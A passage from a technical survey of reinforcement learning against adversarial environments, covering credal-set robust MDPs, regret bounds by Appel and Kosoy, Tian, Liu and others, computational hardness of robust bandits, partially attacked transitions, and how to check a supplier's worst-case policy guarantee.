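Appel and Kosoy reach $\sqrt K$ by a different route. Their agent maintains an estimate of how the environment responds to each policy, and needs to judge which models are compatible with that estimate. An ordinary distance is unsuitable, because an attacker with many options can imitate one with few. They therefore define the distance from a credal set $\Psi$ to a credal set $\Phi$ as

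$$D(\Psi\to\Phi)=\max_{\mu\in\Psi}\min_{\nu\in\Phi}D(\mu,\nu),$$

where $D(\mu,\nu)$ is the Hellinger distance between two distributions, whose square is $1-\sum_x\sqrt{\mu(x)\nu(x)}$. The one-sided distance is zero exactly when $\Psi$ lies inside $\Phi$.

For the relay, the distance from the well-behaved distribution $(0.9,0.1,0)$ to the full credal set is 0, since that distribution is one of the attacker's options. The largest distance from a member of the set to this distribution is about 0.35, attained at the corner $(0.6,0.2,0.2)$. A long record of good behaviour is therefore no evidence against the wide model, because it can only count against models whose credal sets exclude that behaviour.

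### The decision-estimation coefficient

An agent that earns less than some model promises should at least be collecting evidence about that model. The decision-estimation coefficient measures how well the agent can meet this demand. Dylan Foster and coauthors introduced it for models without an attacker, and Appel and Kosoy adapted it to credal sets. Let $\bar M$ be the agent's current estimate and $f_{\bar M}(\pi)$ the reward it predicts for policy $\pi$. Their "fuzzy" version is

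$$\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\bar M)=\min_{p}\max_{\mu}\;\mathbb E\big[V_M-f_{\bar M}(\pi)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb E\big[D^2(\bar M(\pi)\to M(\pi))\big]\le\varepsilon^2.$$

The agent draws its policy $\pi$ from $p$. A notional opponent then puts weights $\mu$ on the models, totaling at most 1, and both expectations use these weights. The opponent tries to put weight on models under which the agent's regret is high, but the constraint limits how much it can put on models that the agent's policies would expose.

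Suppose a sender has one message per episode. Direct sending delivers it with probability 0.5, and the sender estimates that the relay delivers it with probability 0.4. There are two possible models. In the first, the relay delivers with probability at least 0.4, so direct sending is best and $V_M=0.5$. In the second, the relay delivers with probability at least 0.9, so $V_M=0.9$. A sender that always sends directly would never find out if the second model were the true one.

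Let the sender use the relay with probability $x$. Its regret is $0.1x$ under the first model and $0.4+0.1x$ under the second. The squared distance from the estimate to the second model is about 0.155 when the sender uses the relay and 0 when it doesn't. With $\varepsilon^2=0.00155$, the opponent can therefore put a weight of at most $0.01/x$ on the second model. It puts the rest on the first, and the total is

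$$0.4\cdot\frac{0.01}{x}+0.1x.$$

The first term is the loss from missing a good relay, and the second is the loss from testing a bad one. Their sum is smallest at $x=0.2$, where both terms are 0.02. The coefficient for this estimate is therefore 0.04, and it halves if $\varepsilon$ halves.

The full algorithm repeats three steps. It computes an estimate from the history, discards models whose total squared distance from past estimates has grown too large, and draws a policy from the distribution $p$ that attains the minimum. Apart from a small term for the chance that the estimator fails, the regret is at most

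$$2K\,\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon+\alpha,\qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{\beta/K},$$

where $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon$ is now the coefficient for the worst possible estimate, $\beta$ bounds the estimator's total squared distance from any true model, and $\alpha$ bounds its total optimism, the amount by which it overpredicts rewards.

With credal sets, an estimate can be accurate and still very optimistic, which is impossible without an attacker. In an example from Appel and Kosoy, an action earns at least 0.7 on average according to a true model, and in fact earns 0.8. An estimate of 0.9 lies inside the credal set, so its distance to the model is zero, but it is too high by 0.1 in every round.

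### A prediction market as the estimator

To keep both errors small, Appel and Kosoy use a simulated prediction market. Each model has a bettor, and the market's odds serve as the estimate. The bettors start with a total wealth of 1, and each round the algorithm sets the odds so that this total stays the same whatever the outcome. A pessimist starts with half the wealth and bets that rewards will be lower than the odds imply. The models' bettors share nearly all the rest equally.

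Suppose the odds put the relay's delivery probability at 0.4, and one bettor's model puts it at 0.9 or more. The bettor bets as if the probability were 0.9, the nearest value in its credal set. Its wealth is multiplied by 1.66 if the message arrives and by 0.56 if it doesn't. Its expected wealth therefore stays the same if the true probability is 0.4, and grows by 55% per round if it is 0.9. A bettor whose credal set contains the odds places no bet, so the wide models lose no wealth when an attacker behaves well.

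A bettor that starts with a share $1/(2N)$ of the total wealth, where $N$ is the number of models, can multiply its wealth by at most $2N$, because no bettor can own more than the total. If its model is true, the bettor profits whenever the estimate is far from that model, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ the total squared error is at most $\ln(2N/\delta)$. The same argument, applied to the pessimist, bounds the total optimism by order $\sqrt K$.

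### From one inequality per state to $\sqrt K$ regret

This estimator needs a finite class, but there are infinitely many robust MDPs even when the states and actions are fixed. Appel and Kosoy solve this problem by using much simpler models. For each state and step, a simple model specifies one action and one lower bound on the expected value of the reward plus some function of the next state. It places no constraint on the attacker if any other action is taken.

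These models are enough because a guarantee depends on very little of the credal set. In the relay example, a retry is worth 0.659, and the fact that the relay is worth 0.732 follows from the single inequality

$$P(\text{delivered})+0.659\,P(\text{retry})\ge0.732.$$

Every distribution in the relay's credal set satisfies this inequality, and the corner $(0.6,0.2,0.2)$ satisfies it with equality. A sender that knew only the inequality could guarantee as much as one that knew all four corners. Every robust MDP has a simple counterpart that is true whenever the original is, and low regret against the counterpart implies low regret against the original.

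With a modified distance, the decision-estimation coefficient for robust MDPs is at most of order $\sqrt{HSA}\,\varepsilon$, and a custom estimator keeps $\beta$ to the order of $HS^2$, up to logarithms. Substituting $\varepsilon=\sqrt{HS^2/K}$ gives

$$K\cdot\sqrt{HSA}\cdot\sqrt{HS^2/K}=H\sqrt{S^3AK}.$$

The bound covers every robust MDP in which the attacker has at least one strategy that keeps the expected reward from any step to the end of the episode at 1 or less. This class is so large that it also includes the narrow models that let an agent benefit from a mild attacker.

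### What the lower bound characterises

Appel and Kosoy call a problem learnable if some algorithm keeps the regret below a constant times $K^q$ for some $q<1$. A problem is learnable if the coefficient falls at least as fast as some positive power of $\varepsilon$ and the estimator's errors grow sublinearly. Their lower bound implies that no algorithm achieves any such rate if the coefficient falls more slowly than every power of $\varepsilon$.

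The coefficient therefore separates learnable from unlearnable problems but doesn't determine the best rate. When the coefficient is proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/2}$, the upper bound on regret is of order $K^{3/4}$ and the lower bound is of order $K^{1/2}$. When it is proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/3}$, the upper bound is of order $K^{5/6}$ and the lower bound is of order $K^{3/4}$. When it is proportional to $\varepsilon$, as in robust MDPs, the lower bound does not apply.

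### Three bounds and three benchmarks

Tian and colleagues' bound, $H^2(SAK^2)^{1/3}$, and Appel and Kosoy's, $H\sqrt{S^3AK}$, use different reward scales. Tian and colleagues allow a reward of up to 1 per step, so an episode's total can reach $H$. Dividing their bound by $H$ puts it on Appel and Kosoy's scale and gives $H(SAK^2)^{1/3}$. Appel and Kosoy's bound is smaller than this once $K$ exceeds $S^7A$, which is 5.12 billion episodes for 20 states and 4 actions. Comparing the bounds without this conversion would greatly understate the threshold, giving $S^7A/H^6$, or about 328,000 episodes for $H=5$.

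In their second paper, Liu and colleagues prove a bound of $H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AK}$, where $S$ counts the states of all steps together and each step can cost up to 1. With $S$ states per step and the reward scaled to 1 per episode, the formula happens to come out the same. The following figures are for $S=20$, $A=4$ and $H=5$, and ignore constants and logarithms:

| Source | Regret on a common scale | Episodes until the average regret is 0.1 |
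|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | $H(SAK^2)^{1/3}$ | 10 million |
| Appel and Kosoy | $H\sqrt{S^3AK}$ | 80 million |
| Liu and colleagues, second paper | $H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AK}$ | 20 million |

At this accuracy, the bound with the slowest rate in $K$ is the smallest. Appel and Kosoy's bound becomes smaller only when the average regret has fallen to about 0.0125. The $\sqrt K$ rate cannot improve, because an ordinary MDP is a special case and already requires it.

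The three results also compare the agent with different benchmarks. In their first paper, Liu and colleagues object that Appel and Kosoy's guaranteed value lets the attacker respond to the agent's current action, which makes the value smaller and low regret easier to achieve. Tian and colleagues use the value of the game in which both players move at once.

Two measures of regret give different results in the jammer example, where the relays deliver with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$. Suppose the sender alternates between the relays on a fixed schedule and the attacker jams each relay whenever it is used, so no message arrives. Each relay has failed completely at some point, so no true model with separate credal sets for the two relays guarantees more than 0, and the sender has no regret on Appel and Kosoy's measure. On Tian and colleagues' measure, the sender's regret is half a message per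 episode, because choosing relays by coin toss would have delivered half the messages.

But Appel and Kosoy's bound applies to every true model, so it guarantees more against some mild attackers. If $p$ is always 0.8, relay 1 delivers with probability 0.8 in one true model, so the sender's delivery rate must approach 0.8, while the bound of Tian and colleagues guarantees only 0.5.

Liu and colleagues introduce a benchmark that combines both strengths. They call the resulting measure empirical Nash-value regret. Its benchmark is the guaranteed value in a game where the opponent may use, in each state, only the choices it actually made during the run. For the jammer, the three benchmarks are:

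| Values of $p$ during the run | Tian and colleagues | Best true model, Appel and Kosoy | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| always 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The algorithm in their first paper keeps this regret to the order of $\sqrt{LK}$ if the opponent changes its policy $L$ times, and $K^{2/3}$ in the worst case. The algorithm in the second paper achieves regret of order $\sqrt K$ against any opponent. In both papers, the opponent must fix its policy before each episode, and this policy may depend only on the current state and step, whereas Appel and Kosoy's attacker may react to everything that has happened within the episode.

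### The cost of computing the agent's choices

V-learning does little computation per step, but neither $\sqrt K$ algorithm is computationally efficient. Appel and Kosoy's must search over policies and models in every episode. The algorithm in Liu and colleagues' second paper maintains a weight and a separate set of action probabilities for every candidate table of state values. It mixes these probabilities differently in each state to keep its local estimates consistent with the loss of the whole episode. There can be as many as $(HK+1)^S$ tables, which is about $10^{370}$ for 100 states across five steps and 1,000 episodes. Both papers leave open whether an efficient algorithm can achieve $\sqrt K$.

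Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, study the question in a simpler setting with no states. In each round, the learner picks an arm $x$, the attacker picks a distribution from the credal set for that arm, and the learner sees an outcome $y$ drawn from that distribution. A learner counts as efficient if its running time is polynomial in the problem's description and the number of rounds $K$, and its regret is at most $K^{1-c}$ times a polynomial in the description, for some constant $c>0$.

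They find an efficient learner with regret of order $\sqrt K$, up to logarithms, for the case in which

- the arms and the outcomes each form a Euclidean ball;
- the reward is linear in the arm and the outcome;
- the credal set contains all distributions whose mean outcome satisfies $Cy+Bx+d=0$, where the learner doesn't know $B$, $C$ and $d$.

For example, the equation could, for each arm, fix the total output of two servers while the attacker chooses how to split it between them. A further condition keeps the equation's solution set from being nearly tangent to the outcome ball.

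The learner keeps an ellipsoid of the combinations of arm and mean outcome it has found to be possible. It plays one arm repeatedly until the average outcome is enough evidence that the ellipsoid is too small, then enlarges the ellipsoid and picks a new arm. The number of enlargements grows only logarithmically with $K$. The learner doesn't explore directions that the attacker never uses, which does no harm. Picking the arm is a quadratic optimisation problem with six constraints in any number of dimensions, which a known algorithm solves in polynomial time. According to the paper's disclosure, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved the authors' earlier $K^{2/3}$ bound to $\sqrt K$, working from their notes.

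Small changes to this case make it intractable:

- **The outcomes form a simplex** instead of a ball. An arm's guaranteed reward can then be a sum of absolute values, and maximising it over a ball of arms solves MAX-CUT, the NP-hard problem of splitting a graph's nodes into two groups with as many edges as possible between them.
- **The arms form a polytope** given by inequalities, such as a cube. The best arm is then at a corner, a cube in $n$ dimensions has $2^n$ corners, and finding the right one again solves MAX-CUT.
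- **The coefficients of the outcome depend on the arm**, so that the constraints are trilinear. Finding the best arm then reveals the size of the largest group of nodes in a graph that all have edges to one another, a clique.

In all three cases, even a learner that already knew the true model could not find the best arm efficiently unless NP-hard problems have efficient algorithms. This rules out efficient learning too, because one could run an efficient learner against a simulated attacker that always picks the worst outcome, then randomly pick one of the arms it played, and that arm would be nearly optimal.

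A fourth result shows that learning with low regret can be computationally hard even when planning is easy. Each arm is a set of $k$ nodes, and so is each model. If the learner knows the model, the best arm is the same set of nodes. The reward is the share of pairs among the chosen nodes that are joined by an edge. The attacker can show the same graph in every round, and if that graph contains a clique of $k$ nodes, the outcomes are consistent with the model for that clique, which guarantees a reward of 1. A learner with low regret would then have to find a clique of that size, which is NP-hard.

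These results don't settle the question for robust MDPs. The first hardness result needs a continuous ball of arms, so it doesn't carry over just because a distribution over next states is a point in a simplex. With finitely many arms, a robust bandit reduces to an ordinary adversarial bandit, for which efficient algorithms with $\sqrt K$ regret exist. Value iteration makes planning easy in a robust MDP with finitely many states and actions and manageable credal sets, but given the fourth result, we can't conclude that learning is easy as well. Kosoy and Pathak list finding efficient learners for Appel and Kosoy's setting as an open problem.

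### If the agent sees the attacker's moves

The computational problem disappears if the agent learns after each step which action the attacker took. Each combination of state, agent's action and attacker's action has a fixed distribution over next states, which the agent can then estimate by counting, as the sender did with marked logs. Appel and Kosoy cite a polynomial-time algorithm for this case with regret of order $\sqrt{H^3S^3A^3B^3K}$, where $B$ is the number of attacker actions. They consider the assumption unnatural for their purposes, since an agent in the real world rarely sees which distribution the next state was drawn from.

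The dependence on $B$ can be a serious drawback, since ten opponents with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions, and each further opponent doubles that number. The bound of Tian and colleagues does not depend on the opponents' actions. They point out that this bound improves on earlier analyses by a factor exponential in the number of opponents, even when the agent can see all the moves.

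## Learning under attack, measured against the best policy in hindsight

Suppose the jammer blocks relay 2 in 70% of episodes and relay 1 in the rest. A sender that always used relay 1 would deliver 70% of its messages. The benchmarks in the previous section are at most 50% here, so a sender that always picks a relay by coin toss has no regret by any of them. Hindsight regret includes the 20-percentage-point shortfall from 70%, because it compares the sender with the fixed policy that would have done best against the attacker's actual choices.

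The results in this section concern losses instead of rewards. Each step costs between 0 and 1, so an episode of $H$ steps costs at most $H$. Let $V_k(\pi)$ be the expected total loss of policy $\pi$ under the transitions and losses of episode $k$, and let $\pi_k$ be the policy that the agent used in that episode. The hindsight regret is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}V_k(\pi_k)-\min_{\pi}\sum_{k=1}^{K}V_k(\pi).$$

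An agent with low hindsight regret also has low maximin regret. The policy that secures the guaranteed value is one of the candidates for the best policy in hindsight, and no permitted attack can make it do worse than that value in any episode. The best policy in hindsight therefore achieves at least the guaranteed value on average across episodes.

Regret depends on which policies the learner is compared with. For Markov regret, the comparison is only with policies that choose an action from the current state and the step number. History-dependent regret also allows policies that use everything that has happened so far in the episode. The choice makes no difference for a single known kernel, but if the kernel changes between episodes, a history-dependent policy can do better because early observations can show which kernel is in effect.

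For example, suppose each episode consists of two messages, with a return to the start in between, and the jammer chooses a relay by coin toss before each episode and stays there until it ends. A Markov policy can't use the outcome of the first message when it sends the second, so it delivers one message per episode on average. A sender that remembers the outcome knows which relay works and delivers 1.5 on average. Against this stronger benchmark, a sender that tosses a coin for every message has a regret of half a message per episode, although its Markov regret is about zero. *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) shows that the optimal policy must depend on the history when an attacker chooses a new kernel for each episode.

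### When every transition may be attacked

*Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (2013) gave what its authors believed to be the first regret bound for an attacker that chooses both the transitions and the losses. After each episode, the learner sees the whole transition kernel and all the losses, so it can calculate what every policy would have lost and give more weight to those that would have done well.

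In the notation used here, this method's Markov regret is of order $\sqrt{H^3SK\log A}$. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026), in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The bound depends on the number of deterministic Markov policies, $A^{HS}$, only through its logarithm. For 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, the bound is about $118\sqrt K$, ignoring constant factors.

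The method must keep a weight for each of $4^{100}$ policies, which no computer can do. The March version of the 2013 paper left open whether an efficient algorithm could achieve sublinear regret. According to Schlisselberg and colleagues, the conference version showed that achieving sublinear regret is computationally hard, even for a learner that sees everything after each episode.

Most agents see only the states they visit and the losses they incur. Hiding the other losses raises the upper bound on regret only to about $745\sqrt K$, as long as the agent still sees the kernel. Hiding the kernel makes the regret exponential in $H$.

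The proof builds a combination lock. The attacker picks a secret sequence of $H$ actions. At every step, it also randomly makes one of two states good and the other bad. An agent in the good state moves to the next step's good state if it plays the next action in the sequence. Otherwise, it is in the bad state at every remaining step of the episode. The loss at the end is a coin toss, with slightly better odds if the agent played the whole sequence correctly.

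Since the labels change at random, the states the agent sees carry no information about which of its actions were right, so it has to test whole sequences. With 4 actions and 10 steps, there are 1,048,576 of them. The problem is equivalent to a bandit with $A^H$ arms, whose regret is at least of order $\sqrt{A^HK}$. If the agent saw the kernel after each episode, it could determine the right sequence from it.

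With more states, the attacker can set up several such locks, which raises the lower bound to $\sqrt{A^HSK}$. Schlisselberg and colleagues also give an algorithm that matches this bound up to factors polynomial in $H$. Tian and colleagues had already proved a lower bound of order $\sqrt{2^HK}$ for two states and two actions, so they, and later Appel and Kosoy, used the guaranteed value instead.

Competing with history-dependent policies is even harder. Wang and colleagues give an algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt{(SA)^HK}$ and prove a matching lower bound. For the same numbers of states, actions and steps, this regret is about $10^8\sqrt K$. The loss in an episode is at most 10, so the regret can never exceed $10K$, and the upper bound is uninformative until the agent has played about $10^{14}$ episodes.

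### A few attacked steps in a stable environment

These lower bounds require an attacker that controls every step. Schlisselberg and colleagues instead assume that the attacker controls the transitions at $\Lambda$ fixed steps of each episode, while all other transitions follow an unknown kernel that never changes. One of their examples is a communication network with one vulnerable router. At an attacked step, the attacker may choose any transition distribution for each state and action, and may change it in every episode. The losses may change arbitrarily at every step. The agent knows which steps the attacker controls and observes only its own trajectory.

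$\Lambda$ counts the time steps at which the attacker can act, not the locations it controls. If every message reaches the vulnerable router on its third hop, then $\Lambda=1$. In the relay example, however, the sender can return to the start and use the relay again, so an attacker who controls the relay can act at every step where a retry is possible. The model is then almost no improvement over the fully adversarial case, even though only one relay is compromised.

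The model also leaves out any limit on the attack within a step. In the relay example, seven of the ten machines are honest, but an algorithm built for this model can't use that fact, and its guarantee holds even if the attacker controls all ten.

### Why occupancy measures change, and what stays fixed

Algorithms for MDPs with changing losses usually work with an occupancy measure $q_h(s,a)$, the probability that the agent is in state $s$ at step $h$ and takes action $a$. The expected loss is the sum of these probabilities times the corresponding losses, so it is linear in $q$. If the transitions are fixed, each policy has one occupancy measure, and the agent can search the convex set of all such measures.

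When a step is attacked, the same policy can have different occupancy measures in different episodes. Suppose the first hop of a packet is attacked and leads to gateway X or gateway Y. At X, the sender's policy picks the fast line with probability 0.7. If the attacker directs the packet to X with probability 0.9 in one episode and 0.2 in the next, the probability of being at X and picking the fast line drops from 0.63 to 0.14 under the same policy. The best policy in hindsight therefore has no single occupancy measure for the agent to aim for.

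Recording the outcomes of the attacked steps separately solves this problem. A condition $c$ lists the state, action and next state for each attacked step so far. The conditioned occupancy measure $\mu_h(s,a,c)$ is the probability that the agent reaches $s$, takes $a$ and meets condition $c$, calculated as if each attacked transition in $c$ had probability 1 given its state and action. It depends only on the policy and the stable transitions. For the packet, $\mu$ is 0.7 in both episodes.

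The attacker's part is a separate factor,

$$\varrho_k(c)=\prod_{h'}p^k_{h'}(s_{h'+1}\mid s_{h'},a_{h'}),$$

where the product runs over the attacked steps in $c$, and $p^k_{h'}$ is the attacker's choice in episode $k$. In the example, this factor is 0.9 and then 0.2. The ordinary occupancy measure is

$$q^k_h(s,a)=\sum_c\mu_h(s,a,c)\,\varrho_k(c),$$

which gives $0.7\cdot0.9=0.63$ and $0.7\cdot0.2=0.14$.

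The agent needs to remember only the current state and the outcomes of the attacked steps, because for every history-dependent policy, some policy that uses only this information has the same expected loss. The agent can therefore compete with all history-dependent policies while searching only over conditioned occupancy measures.

### The algorithm's loop

The algorithm starts with a uniform $\mu$ and repeats five steps:

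1. Play an episode, choosing each action from the current state and the outcomes of the attacked steps so far.
2. Update the counts of the stable transitions and the confidence intervals around their probabilities. These intervals determine which conditioned occupancy measures are still possible.
3. For each combination $(s,a,c)$ that occurred, compute an upper bound $u$ on the value of $\mu$ under the policy just played.
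4. Estimate the loss of each such combination as the observed loss divided by $u$ plus a small constant. All other combinations get an estimate of zero.
5. Pick the next $\mu$ by balancing low estimated loss against closeness to the current $\mu$, and derive the next policy from it.

The fifth step is online mirror descent, a standard method. The fourth step lets the agent cope with attacks whose probabilities it never learns. Suppose picking the fast line at X has a loss of 1, $u$ is exactly 0.7, and the small constant is negligible. The estimate is $1/0.7\approx1.43$ when the combination occurs. In the first episode, it occurs with probability 0.63, so the average estimate is 0.9. In the second, it occurs with probability 0.14, so the average is 0.2. These averages equal the loss times $\varrho_k(c)$, which is what the agent needs. An outcome that the attacker rarely allows appears less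 often in the data, so it adds less to the average.

### Bounds for known attacked steps

The table gives the leading term of the regret, without constants and logarithms.

| Position of the attacked steps | Benchmark | Leading term |
|---|---|---|
| anywhere | history-dependent | $HS^\Lambda\sqrt{SA^{\Lambda+1}K}$ |
| consecutive | history-dependent | $H\sqrt{S^{\Lambda+2}A^{\Lambda+1}K}$ |
| consecutive | Markov | $H\sqrt{S^3A^{\Lambda+1}K}$ |

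Each bound also includes $\sqrt{H^4S^2AK}+H^3S^2A$, most of which is the cost of learning the stable transitions.

The factor $S^\Lambda$ arises because $\mu$ is computed as if every outcome of an attacked step had probability 1. After one attacked step, the entries of $\mu$ sum to $S$ instead of 1, and each further attacked step multiplies the sum by $S$.

For consecutive steps and history-dependent policies, the paper gives two different exponents of $S$. The abstract has $\Lambda+1$, as does the last line of the proof, while the theorem and its restatement in the appendix have $\Lambda+2$. The proof bounds the main part of the regret by

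$$\frac{HS^\Lambda}{\eta}+\eta\,HS^2A^{\Lambda+1}K,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size of the mirror descent. The two terms are equal at $\eta=\sqrt{S^{\Lambda-2}/(A^{\Lambda+1}K)}$, and their sum then has the exponent $\Lambda+2$. The last line of the proof uses $\sqrt{S^{\Lambda-1}/(A^{\Lambda+1}K)}$ instead. This gives the first term the exponent $\Lambda+1$ but raises that of the second to $\Lambda+3$. The proof therefore supports only $\Lambda+2$. A single attacked step is always "consecutive", and with this exponent all three formulas agree for $\Lambda=1$, as they should.

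For $S=10$, $A=4$, $H=10$ and one attacked step, the abstract's formula gives a leading term of $400\sqrt K$, and the theorem's gives about $1{,}265\sqrt K$. The discrepancy matters little here because the added term $\sqrt{H^4S^2AK}$ is larger than both, at $2{,}000\sqrt K$. By this bound, learning the eight stable transitions of each episode then adds more regret than dealing with the attacked one.

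Adding everything up with the theorem's exponent gives about $3{,}300\sqrt K+400{,}000$. This falls below the trivial limit of $10K$ after roughly 180,000 episodes, compared with $10^{14}$ when the attacker controls every step. The advantage shrinks quickly as the number of attacked steps grows. The following leading terms are multiples of $\sqrt K$:

| Attacked steps | Anywhere | Consecutive | Consecutive, Markov benchmark |
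|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,265 | 1,265 | 1,265 |
| 2 | 25,300 | 8,000 | 2,530 |
| 3 | 506,000 | 50,600 | 5,060 |
| 5 | 202 million | 2.02 million | 20,200 |

With five scattered steps, the bound is already worse than the $10^8\sqrt K$ that Wang and colleagues achieve without any stable steps, so an agent would do better to treat the whole episode as attacked.

The Markov column grows more slowly because a second algorithm treats a block of consecutive attacked steps as one decision. On entering the block, the agent picks a plan that assigns an action to every state at every step. The condition then involves only the state on entry, the plan and the state on exit, so the entries of $\mu$ sum to at most $S$, however long the block is.

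With 10 states and 4 actions, there are about $10^{12}$ such plans for two steps. But one episode provides information about every plan that would have led to the same actions, and two steps allow only 16 action sequences. The regret therefore depends on $A^\Lambda$, not on the number of plans. The first algorithm runs in time polynomial in $S^\Lambda$, $A^\Lambda$, $K$ and $H$. Schlisselberg and colleagues describe the second as computationally inefficient and leave open whether a faster one exists.

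### If the agent doesn't know which steps are attacked

An agent that knows only the number $\Lambda$ of attacked steps can run a separate copy of the algorithm for each possible choice of $\Lambda$ steps. There are roughly $H^\Lambda$ choices, and one of them matches the steps that are actually attacked. Before each episode, a bandit algorithm picks which copy to play, based on how well the copies have done so far.

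Only the copy that plays gets useful data, so if the correct copy does badly at first and the bandit algorithm stops picking it, it never improves. The agent therefore picks a copy at random in a fraction $\xi$ of the episodes. This exploration adds regret on the order of $\xi K$, and the errors from having little data add regret on the order of $\sqrt{K/\xi}$. Both are of order $K^{2/3}$ when $\xi=K^{-1/3}$.

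Over a million episodes, $K^{2/3}$ is 10,000 and $\sqrt K$ is 1,000, so not knowing which steps the attacker controls can greatly increase regret. Schlisselberg and colleagues doubt that $K^{2/3}$ is the best possible rate. They attribute it to the generic reduction and suggest algorithms that account directly for the uncertainty about which steps the attacker controls.

### Attacks measured by their total deviation

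The corruption model instead limits the attacker through $C$, the total amount by which the actual transitions deviate from a fixed base kernel over the whole run. The best known algorithms have regret of order $\sqrt K+C$, up to factors that don't depend on $K$. When regret is measured against the best policy for the base model and the attacker may also corrupt the losses, the total deviation in the losses adds a similar term. Schlisselberg and colleagues cite a matching lower bound for that case.

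This works well for rare attacks at unpredictable times. Suppose the relay normally has the distribution $(0.9,0.1,0)$ and an attack changes it to $(0.6,0.2,0.2)$, an $L_1$ deviation of 0.6. If the attacker attacks 50 of 10,000 messages, $C$ is $50 \times 0.6 = 30$, which is small compared with $\sqrt K=100$.

If the attacker strikes every message, $C$ is at least 6,000. A sender that always sent directly would fall short of the relay's guaranteed value by only about 470 in total, so a regret bound of 6,000 is useless. In general, a permanent attack on a single state that the agent keeps visiting makes $C$ grow linearly with $K$. Yu and Mannor's earlier bound (2009), which depends on how much the transitions vary, has the same problem.

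The two models therefore suit different attackers. The corruption model allows an attack at any step but counts each one toward the total corruption. The model with $\Lambda$ attacked steps allows unlimited interference, but only at those few fixed steps.

### Choosing a benchmark

Hindsight regret holds the attacker's past choices fixed, which can make its benchmark misleading. Suppose a sender always uses relay 1, and the attacker notices and always jams it. In hindsight, relay 2 would have delivered every message, so the benchmark is 100%. But if the sender had always used relay 2, the attacker would have jammed that one instead. The sender couldn't have achieved 100% by committing to either relay, though it could have secured the guaranteed value of 50%.

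If the attacker's habits don't depend on the agent, the hindsight benchmark is realistic and usually higher. The agent can count on the benchmark minus the average regret, so the choice of benchmark also depends on the number of episodes. With losses of up to 10 per episode, the $\sqrt K$ bound of Appel and Kosoy becomes $H^2\sqrt{S^3AK}$, or about $6{,}300\sqrt K$ for the sizes used above. The hindsight bound for one known attacked step is about $3{,}300\sqrt K$ once $K$ is large, so hindsight regret gives the better guarantee even if the two benchmarks are equal.

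With two scattered attacked steps, the hindsight bound rises to about $27{,}300\sqrt K$. If the best policy in hindsight beats the guaranteed value by 1 per episode, the hindsight guarantee becomes better after about 440 million episodes. If the attacker controls every step, this takes about $10^{16}$ episodes. These figures ignore constant and logarithmic factors, so they are order-of-magnitude estimates at best.

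As a rule, an agent should aim for low hindsight regret if the attacker can act only at one or two known steps and doesn't adapt to the agent's policy, and if there are enough episodes to learn the attacker's habits. If the attacker can act at any step or responds to what the agent does, low maximin regret is the better goal.

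## Checking what a stated guarantee covers

Suppose a supplier offers the sender a policy that tosses a coin for each attempt, using the relay on heads and sending directly on tails. The supplier claims that the policy earns at least 0.80 per message whatever the relay's attacker does, because it earned that much in simulations against an attacker that delayed every message it handled. The sender can judge this claim by working out the least the policy can earn, without finding the best policy.

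### Solving the attacker's problem

Once the agent fixes a stationary policy $\pi$, the attacker faces its own MDP. In state $s$, the attacker's action is to pick a member $P_s$ of $\mathcal P_s$, and the next state is then $s'$ with probability $\sum_a\pi(s,a)P(s,a,s')$. The attacker's rewards are the agent's losses. Grand-Clément calls this the adversarial MDP and constructs it for any stationary policy and any compact state-rectangular set.

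The attacker's optimal value is minus the policy's worst-case value $v^\pi$, which solves

$$v(s)=\min_{P_s\in\mathcal P_s}\sum_a\pi(s,a)\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\big(r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big).$$

Value iteration and policy iteration both work here, and both produce a single transition kernel that is the worst case from every starting state. The credal set does not have to be convex.

For the coin-toss policy, policy iteration can start from the supplier's own simulated attacker. If the attacker delays everything, a message is worth 0.803 and a retry 0.723. At these values, an attempt through the relay is worth 0.889 to the sender, but the attacker could reduce this to 0.745 by losing 0.2 of the messages and delaying 0.1. Against that attack, the policy's value solves

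$$v=\tfrac12(0.5+0.27v)+\tfrac12(0.6+0.18v),$$

so $v=0.55/0.775\approx0.710$. None of the other corners of the credal set lowers this further. The exact worst-case value is therefore 0.710, and the supplier's claim is false.

A supplier can also make a true claim easy to verify by providing a table $v$ in which no entry exceeds the right side of the equation above. Grand-Clément writes the evaluation as a convex program that maximises $\sum_s v(s)$ over all such tables. Each one is a valid guarantee, because applying the right side repeatedly never lowers any entry and converges to $v^\pi$. The sender can check the table by computing one inner minimum per state. For the coin-toss policy, 0.70 passes because $0.55+0.225\cdot0.70=0.7075$, which is at least 0.70. A single permitted kernel with a return below the claimed value refutes a claim.

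The worst kernel is also useful for testing software. In a simulation of 10,000 messages against it, the average should be within about 0.01 of 0.710. A clearly lower average suggests that the program doesn't implement the policy the sender evaluated, or that the simulator or the calculation contains an error. But simulations can't replace the calculation, because they only cover the attacks someone thought to try.

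If the policy has finite memory, the checker can add that memory to the state. The attacker can then react to the memory as well, so the result is exact for an adaptive attacker but may be too low for a committed one. For the sender that tosses a coin once and then settles on a relay, this calculation gives 0.45, although the policy guarantees 2.37 against a jammer that can't move.

### If the truth lies slightly outside the set

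This evaluation assumes that each true distribution $Q(s,a)$ is in its credal set $K(s,a)$. Suppose instead that $Q(s,a)$ is only within total variation distance $\delta$ of some member of $K(s,a)$, so that moving at most $\delta$ of its probability would bring it into the set.

Let $z(s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma v^\pi(s')$, and let "span" be the largest difference between two entries of $z$ for any state and action. Moving $\delta$ of the probability lowers the expected value of $z$ by at most $\delta\cdot\text{span}$. One step under $Q$, with $v^\pi$ as the value of the next state, is therefore worth at least $v^\pi(s)-\delta\cdot\text{span}$. Now let $D$ be the largest amount by which the policy's true values fall below $v^\pi$. Using the true values for the next state costs at most another $\gamma D$, so

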